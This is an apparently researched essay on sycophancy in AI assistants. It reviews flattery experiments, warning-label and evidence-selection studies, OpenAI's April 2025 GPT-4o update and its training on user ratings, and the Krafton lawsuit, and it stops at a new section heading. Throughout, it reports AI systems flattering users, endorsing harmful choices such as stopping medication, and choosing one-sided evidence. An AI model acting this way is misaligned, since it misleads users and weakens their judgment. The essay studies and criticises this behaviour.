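In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) pooled earlier studies of how people judge those who ingratiate themselves. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on liking. The effects depended on how transparent the ingratiation was and on whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

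*Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (Vonk, 2002) found that people who were flattered liked the flatterer more than observers did and more readily took the praise at face value. Vonk attributed this to their wish to think well of themselves. If that is right, flattery from an AI assistant could have the same effect, even if it isn't especially skilled.

Recognising flattery doesn't necessarily stop it from working. Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, had people read a shop's leaflet that complimented their taste in clothes. They could see it was a sales pitch and corrected for this in their considered opinion of the shop, but their automatic reaction was still more favourable.

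In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Those who knew that its praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing still rated their own performance and the computer more highly than people who received neutral feedback did. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere. The experiment was small and tested only praise, whereas a modern assistant can also give reasons for thinking that the user is right.

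### How much flattery there is to notice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared personal advice from 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with advice from newspaper columnists and Reddit users. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

This figure is a difference in percentage points, as The Decoder reported. The human rate was 39%, and the detailed results in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint give rates of 77% to 94% for the models, with an average of 87%. The gap on these questions is therefore about 48 points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead described a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm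 the user, which would put the model's rate at about 58%.

Those rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were more than half of the replies from every model and from the human advisers. When all replies are counted, the models explicitly affirmed the user's action about 25% of the time and the human advisers about 12%. The gap in percentage points is much smaller, but the models still affirmed users about twice as often.

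Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, so the rates may differ for current assistants.

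### What it does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between participants who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

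| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The friendliness of the reply did not significantly affect either judgment. In the live chats, participants also rated the flattering model's responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

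These differences probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the study didn't compare flattery with honest advice. In the live chats, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so some of the gap may come from people it made feel unduly guilty. The researchers also chose conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, so many participants may have been correct to think they were in the right.

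The experiments used this design because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. But the results mainly show that people move towards an AI's verdict, whatever that verdict is. Measuring the harm from flattery would require a third model that judged each dispute on its merits.

### Noticing it

Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, reports that participants described the flattering and critical models as objective at the same rate, and takes this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. One measure behind this claim is rather weak. When participants wrote down their impressions, only 7% of those with the flattering model and 8% of those with the critical one mentioned objectivity or lack of bias. Some participants may also have noticed that the model agreed with them and thought the agreement was deserved.

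Political conversations provide clearer evidence. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. This is partly reasonable, since someone who is confident of an answer should think better of an adviser who gives the same one, but it also makes a yes-man seem to have excellent judgment.

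In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice sycophancy when it harms their work. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two prediction models, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one task and a more corrective one for the other. The chatbots were meant to differ only when a student had a misconception, which the sycophantic one endorsed and the other corrected.

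Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the prediction model's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots misguided questions at similar rates, but spent more time acting on bad advice from the sycophantic one.

When the researchers asked how the chatbots differed, 12 students said they had noticed no difference. Five mentioned something unrelated to agreement, such as formatting, and only seven described anything like sycophancy. On average, the students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They did sense some of the consequences, and thought the corrective chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and helped them improve the prediction model more. But several attributed the difference to their own questions. One student,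 who claimed to distrust agreeable chatbots and prefer a rude one, blamed their own uninformed questions for doing worse with the sycophantic chatbot.

The experiment was small, and the students' results varied widely. Both chatbots received notes on each student's misconceptions, which another model had prepared using the solutions to the task. An ordinary assistant might not correct beginners as well as the corrective chatbot did, so the gap between the two chatbots may be larger than in normal use.

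Outside the laboratory, some users notice flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People complained about replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", and caught ChatGPT reversing its answer when they reworded a question. Some tried the same prompt on other assistants. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed ideas with deliberately weak business logic, and it supported them all.

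That user's test is a good one, because it shows directly how often the assistant approves bad plans.

The findings from the forum and the laboratory may differ partly because flattery is hard to detect in one conversation. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time and wonders whether an assistant is a perfect judge or a yes-man. A perfect judge would agree with the user 80% of the time, while a yes-man would always agree. One agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is a yes-man by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, but ten in a row multiply them by about 9. Bo and colleagues' students had 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot, whereas many people on the forum had presumably used ChatGPT for months.

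Even so, the forum can't show how common such users are, because Noshin and colleagues searched for words associated with sycophancy and so were bound to find people who had noticed it. Some had noticed only after it had misled them. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user lost all motivation on learning that the praise was worthless.

### Disliking it

People who notice flattery react to it in different ways. Noshin and colleagues made a rough count using word lists and found negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.5% of the discussions and positive feelings in 10%. Some users wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, skipped over its compliments or switched to another assistant. Others valued its affirmation, especially if they were isolated or recovering from trauma. A few compared it to the unconditional acceptance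 that some therapists offer their clients.

It is also easier to complain about flattery than to enjoy an assistant that avoids it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version received no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version was told to support the user and criticise only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even at the expense of the facts.

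All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on neutral general-knowledge questions. But in a test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, including whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary one for trust. Its average score for respect was 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version.

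The policy questions had no agreed answer and these people never saw the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so a warmer assistant might be able to disagree just as often without losing approval.

Users did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on the benchmarks. This result gives developers little reason to make an assistant more sycophantic than the ordinary version, although the objective version's ratings give them a reason not to make it much less sycophantic.

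### Resisting it

Knowing that advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to help people resist it. In one experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted it less and thought its reply was worse, but its flattery or criticism influenced their judgment about as much as it did for those who thought a person had written it.

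*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling people about the sycophancy itself. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the chat saying only that the chatbot was an AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. A third group's banner also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

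Identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The next table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of the two fuller warnings compared with no banner.

| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
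| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI but don't reliably reduce its influence.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09 with the strongest warning, nearly as much as their trust in the chatbot's ability did. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. They couldn't rule that out for this belief, since the margin of error allowed a fall of up to 0.20, but they could for the strongest warning's effect on willingness to make amends.

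But even a fall of 0.20 would be modest. The results of Cheng and colleagues' live chats imply that people who talked to the flattering model and people who talked to the critical one differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations on the same question, so a warning would at best undo about a third of that gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why warnings have so little effect. The chatbot made people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings didn't significantly reduce that feeling. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves.

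Another likely reason is that a warning doesn't supply the arguments the chatbot left out, so a user who ignores the compliments or discounts the chatbot's verdict has still heard only one side. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' flattering model mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided choice of facts made people's political attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

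There is also evidence on the other side. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the four versions of the assistant. In a second experiment, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails, which were complaints about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, may have been too easy to write for better advice to matter much.

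The result on opinions counts changes in any direction, which weakens it as evidence of resistance. With the objective version, people moved further from the neutral point in 19% of discussions, compared with 26% to 28% for the other versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary version, although this difference became less certain after correcting for the number of tests. An agreeable assistant might therefore harden opinions while a critical one softens them, even if both change equally many. This would be consistent with Rathje and colleagues' findings.

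### Flattery without onlookers

Colleagues who overhear someone flattering the boss can roll their eyes or warn the boss, and they can compare what the flatterer told each of them. In a private conversation with an AI assistant, no one else hears the flattery, and the user doesn't see what the assistant told other people.

The main obstacle to noticing flattery may be that users lose the chance to compare what they were told. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The strongly sycophantic version told both parties they weren't at fault in 63% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the ordinary version and 19% for the objective one. Sometimes neither party is to blame, but a colleague who routinely reassured both sides would be found out as soon as they spoke to each other. Two people who consult an assistant separately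 may never learn that it reassured them both.

It isn't yet clear how much better an onlooker would be at noticing flattery from an AI assistant. Participants who imagined themselves in someone else's dispute were swayed more than those who discussed their own, but they may not represent onlookers, because they were asked to take the part of the person receiving the advice. They also read a single blunt verdict instead of having a conversation. A better test would show each conversation to a stranger with no stake in the dispute, and ask both the stranger and the user whether the assistant had been fair. If Vonk's explanation applies to AI, the stranger should notice the flattery more often than the user.

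Users can supply some of the missing scrutiny themselves. They can show the conversation to a friend, or start a new conversation and describe a quarrel as the other person would. A second assistant is a less dependable check, because it may share the first one's tendency to side with users. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users more often than human advisers did when they took a clear position.

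## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a test case

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and people began posting replies in which it praised almost anything they told it. The posts opened ChatGPT's flattery to public scrutiny, which private conversations usually escape. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained itself in two blog posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

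OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying ones, as the BBC's Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

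One user reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual journey. According to CNN (2025), it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked. Another user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply: "It's not just smart — it's genius." The user said ChatGPT had also recommended putting $30,000 into the business.

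The screenshots users posted are mostly examples of social sycophancy. Users chose the most striking replies, and some wrote absurd prompts as a test, so the screenshots show the extremes of the model's behavior and can't be used to estimate how often it behaved this way.

The update's sycophancy more likely came from a change in training than from the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the old prompt had an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one had an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had said that the old prompt had unintended effects, but OpenAI later said that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been there for much longer.

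### The change in training

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The developers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

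Neither post gives the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
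| 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If two changes each shift a quarter of the weight to users' ratings, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The real changes probably didn't simply add up, since better memory and newer data don't obviously change the weight on users' ratings. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally.

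Under the new signal, the person who wrote the prompt also graded the answer. Shapira and colleagues expected this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. The incident is therefore a real-world counterpart to Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users. It is weaker evidence about causes, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report retraining the model without the ratings. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment.

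There is also reason to doubt that the ratings were the whole cause. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. If he was right, some of the problem was older than the April update.

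User ratings may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, while the second describes a reward based on that feedback as new in the April update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings differently. Imitation and example responses are other possible sources, as they were in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied.

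### The decision to launch

Before launching an update, OpenAI runs automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts, has experienced staff talk to the model, and checks its safety. It then runs an A/B test, which compares results from a small share of users trying the new version with those for the existing one. The April update did well on the automatic tests. Trial users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

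Some of the OpenAI staff who tried the update before launch said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts were uneasy. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

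It isn't clear how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that the update felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. The employees' account is less favourable to OpenAI, because overruling a team that had identified the problem is harder to excuse than overruling a vague impression.

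Even without that warning, the A/B test deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings. Suppose a more useful model and a merely more flattering one would each win such a test 80% of the time. A win then would not help OpenAI tell which one it had built, just as a yes-man's approval doesn't show whether a plan is good.

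The expert testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on users' ratings. Its strength depends on how often they raised doubts about other updates. If they doubted one in five good updates and three in five sycophantic ones, their doubts should have tripled the odds that this one was sycophantic. If they objected to almost everything, OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for ignoring them. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had raised similar doubts before.

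### A courtier or a bad metric

The episode can be told as a story about courtiers at two levels. The model learned to please the people who rated it, and the company then trusted favorable numbers over uneasy advisers. A plainer account is that OpenAI gave one metric too much weight and lacked a test that would have revealed the mistake. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* compares OpenAI's second post to a good postmortem of a service outage.

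The two accounts describe much the same mechanism in the model, with different emphases. The comparison with a courtier explains why the error took the form of flattery, since too much weight on a signal for brevity, for example, would presumably have made the answers curt instead. The comparison also explains why the trial users didn't flag the problem, since they were the people the model had learned to please.

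The plainer account explains the timing better. Engineers changed what training rewarded, and the model didn't become more ambitious in late April. The incident can be explained without assuming that the model had a plan.

If a bad metric caused the sycophancy, a better one should reduce it, and there is some evidence that it did. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, similar to the penalty Shapira and colleagues later proposed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

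OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it compared GPT-5 with a later version of GPT-4o than the one it withdrew. If the tests used the same kind of scoring as the training, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the forms of flattery that the scoring detects. Even so, a drop of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can't control sycophancy.

The yes-man comparison fits the model better than it fits OpenAI. The company did have a reason to welcome the trial results, because the rate at which users came back had become an important measure there by April 2025. But royal courts and companies usually go wrong because nobody dares to tell the boss, whereas OpenAI's testers voiced their doubts and their managers gave those doubts too little weight. Protecting the testers from retaliation would have changed nothing, but letting their doubts block a launch might have.

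The favorable trial results also probably reflected what users thought, unlike a yes-man's praise for a plan. OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' liking for the new model as a sign that it was good for them.

The missing test probably doesn't explain the launch by itself, because its absence also needs explaining. OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy and had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" without making a test for it part of the launch process. This may have been simple neglect, since the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered ways that malicious users might do harm, and an overly kind model would pass those. A desire for more usage might also have made the company slow to build a test that would count against a popular update. The public evidence doesn't settle which of these mattered more. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US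 government technologists, lists who approved the release and what the company already knew about the risk among the questions still open in July 2025.

The comparison with human yes-men is least helpful when it comes to fixing the problem. A president who discovers that his advisers are yes-men can't return them to an earlier state, so he has to replace them or slowly persuade them that candour is safe. OpenAI reduced much of the flattery overnight by rewriting a few sentences of the model's instructions. It then replaced the model with an earlier version for all its users in about a day, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

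OpenAI quickly undid the update, but it restored a version that Altman had also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT went on acting as a yes-man for some people through the spring and summer, and they found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. These cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they do show that undoing one update didn't end the concern. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, argued that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

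The incident may also lead us to overestimate how quickly users will notice sycophancy. The replies were so extravagant that people posted them as jokes. A model that flattered more skilfully could have won the same A/B test without public complaint.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

Across its two posts, OpenAI promised several changes, including:

- adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
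- treating problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions;
- giving more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases letting volunteers try an "alpha" version first;
- changing how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily;
- letting users choose among several default personalities;
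- announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

The GPT-5 results show that OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy before a major launch. OpenAI also introduced test sets that covered emotional reliance on the chatbot with an October 2025 update, which it developed with the help of more than 170 mental health experts.

There is less evidence that a bad result, or an uneasy tester, would now stop a launch. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. That process is stricter than the one used in April 2025, but alignment covers much more than flattery, and a formal evaluation doesn't show what OpenAI would do if expert testers disliked a model that passed. The best evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because its testers were uneasy, despite good evaluation results.

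By late 2025, OpenAI let users choose from personalities that included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This could either reduce or increase sycophancy, because it helps people who want criticism but also lets those who enjoy agreement choose a warmer assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth made them more likely to endorse users' mistakes.

The promise about feedback is the hardest to check. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise in either post to stop training on users' ratings. Users' preferences still helped train GPT-5's router, which chooses the model for each question but doesn't write the answers.

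Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The April trial results had looked so good because they were judged against this kind of target, although a growth target isn't itself a training reward.

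Outsiders have gained somewhat more access since then. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't published the technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. In November 2026, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. That work isn't specifically about sycophancy, but a subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served in June 2026 demands OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records might show how much the hope of keeping users influenced the decision to launch the update.

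## AI assistants as advisers to executives, officials and other powerful people

Flattery from an AI assistant should matter most to people who hear little honest criticism from anyone else, such as chief executives. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed 451 chief executives of American public companies and more than 3,000 of the managers and directors they dealt with. Over a year, the average colleague exaggerated praise of the chief executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.64 times and overstated agreement 3.31 times. Executives with high social status received more of both, especially from people with less status.

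The executives who received the most flattery and agreement tended to rate their own judgment and leadership more favourably than their peers did. When their companies performed poorly, these overconfident executives were slower to change strategy, and performance tended to stay poor. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2012), where one of the researchers worked, heavy flattery combined with long underperformance raised a chief executive's chance of dismissal by as much as 64%.

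The survey can't prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, and the correlation between them was modest, at 0.24. But the results changed little when the researchers accounted for how overconfident the executives had been a year earlier. Colleagues didn't see the flattered executives as noticeably worse leaders.

Flattery can also damage leaders' reputations if people see them reward it. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies with 4,612 people, which found that observers often think a leader who grants favours to a flatterer has naively fallen for the flattery. They then see the leader as less competent and the organisation as less fair. An AI assistant doesn't ask for a promotion, so a leader who enjoys its praise won't give it an undeserved one. But the leader also has less reason to resist the praise, since nobody sees a favour being granted.

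### How a leader's opinion can come back as advice

TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a guide for executives, describes how an assistant could turn a leader's preference into what looks like independent analysis. A chief executive who wants to sell a division might ask an assistant to "explain why divestment is correct". The assistant finds supporting arguments, smooths over inconsistencies and produces a polished recommendation. If the executive then shows it to colleagues, anyone who disagrees has to argue against both the boss and an apparently neutral report.

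Experimental evidence supports the first step, in which the wording of the request shapes the answer. TechTarget cites a study by the AI Security Institute, *Ask Don't Tell*, which found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users stated the same claim as a fact, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and the gap widened as they sounded more certain. Flattery from people could therefore make flattery from AI worse, because an executive who has become overconfident from it is presumably more likely to state a claim than ask a question.

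A leader can also influence the answer without stating a conclusion. An executive who describes a colleague as obstructive gives the assistant only one side of the story, and the assistant may recommend disciplining someone who had only questioned a bad strategy. In a budget review, calling one business unit "core" and another "legacy" might lead the assistant to assume faster growth for the first. The spreadsheet would look objective, although the leader's opinion had determined its inputs. These risks are plausible, but TechTarget doesn't cite any company where they have caused harm.

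The final step, in which leaders consult people less, is even harder to demonstrate. Park and colleagues give some reason to worry, because executives who sought more advice from managers outside their circle of friends, or with different professional backgrounds, were more likely to change strategy. An assistant available at any hour could replace some of those conversations. It could also improve them, if the leader uses it to think through the obvious objections beforehand. A Deloitte survey cited by TechTarget found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, but this doesn't show whom they would otherwise have asked.

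### Becoming more confident without learning anything

An assistant can strengthen a mistaken belief while saying only true things. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how this can happen even to someone who reasons correctly from the evidence, if they don't realise how the assistant chose it.

Suppose a chief executive wants to know whether customers are leaving because of high prices or poor service, and thinks each is equally likely. If price is the cause, 80% of complaints will mention it, compared with 40% if service is the cause. The executive tells an assistant that price seems to be the problem and asks for some typical complaints. The assistant picks ten in the proportions expected if the executive were right, so eight mention price and two don't.

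If these ten complaints were a random sample, each one that mentions price would double the odds that price is the cause, and each one that doesn't would divide them by three. With eight that mention price and two that don't, the odds would rise from 1 to about 28, and the executive should be 97% sure. But the assistant would have picked much the same complaints whatever the cause was, so the executive should still be only 50% sure. Like a yes-man's approval, the complaints carry no information, but they are quite convincing because two of the ten don't support the executive's theory.

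Batista and Griffiths prove that people who get their evidence this way make no progress on average. These people become more confident in the theory they started with, whether it is right or wrong.

They tested this with a puzzle based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In puzzles like this, many people first guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules and so seems to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 shows that it is too narrow.

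The 557 participants, recruited online, each saw three sequences. After each one, they gave their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the second and third sequences, with different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour, with no instructions about which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
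| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. They also became much less confident, which was reasonable because about 70% of them still had the wrong answer.

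A fifth group used a chatbot told to validate their thinking enthusiastically, with no instructions about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no more harm than the default behaviour. A leader who asks an assistant to leave out the compliments may therefore still get a one-sided selection of evidence. Checking the assistant's facts may not help either, because sequences like 8-10-12 do fit the true rule. For the complaints, it would be better to ask for ten chosen at random.

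The experiment has some weaknesses. The difference in discovery between people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and those whose guesses it contradicted wasn't statistically significant. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses were confirmed, so the people who finished may not have been comparable. The default chatbot may also have produced matching sequences because they were a natural way to continue the game. That would have little to do with a habit of seeking approval, although it would mislead users just the same.

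A five-minute puzzle that paid $1.10 is also very different from a decision about a merger or a war. No published experiment appears to have tested how a sycophantic assistant affects people with real power. They might resist it better than online volunteers do, because they have more experience of flatterers and can pay experts to check its answers, or less well if years of flattery have made them overconfident. Another reason for caution is a 2026 working paper from Carnegie Mellon University, cited by TechTarget, in which a measurably sycophantic AI still moved people away from their starting positions on average.

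### A chief executive and ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a powerful person taking advice from an AI assistant comes from *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a Delaware lawsuit over a video game company. The judge who heard it describes the events in detail (Will, 2026).

In 2021, the South Korean publisher Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's three leaders in control and let Krafton fire them only for specific kinds of misconduct. By May 2025, Krafton expected a new game to trigger a payment of about $192 million, or $242 million in the best case. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought Krafton had already overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

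Kim began to consider firing the studio's leaders. On 2 June, Krafton's head of corporate development warned him that dismissing them for cause wouldn't cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then turned to ChatGPT and got the answer that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He still used the chatbot to develop what the judge called a "takeover" strategy. Krafton locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and fired all three leaders. In March 2026, the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract, gave the studio's chief executive his job back and extended the period for earning the payment.

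The harm is clear, but sycophancy may not have caused it. Kim wanted to avoid the payment before he consulted ChatGPT, and both his colleague and the chatbot initially told him something he didn't want to hear. The law firm Sidley calls the dismissal "ChatGPT-informed" in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, which seems fair, but saying that ChatGPT caused the dismissal would go too far.

ChatGPT's part in the plan looks more like obedience than flattery. A boss who ignores a colleague's warning usually has to find someone else to help, and that person may object too. With an AI assistant, he can change the request from "can I do this?" to "how would I do this?" If the assistant answers the second question without repeating its warning, the warning has little effect.

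The case also shows that other people can sometimes see what an assistant tells a leader. Sidley warns that executives' conversations with AI may not be protected by legal privilege and can become evidence in court. That risk might make some leaders more careful, but litigation exposes bad advice only after they have acted on it.

### Staff who put AI between themselves and the leader

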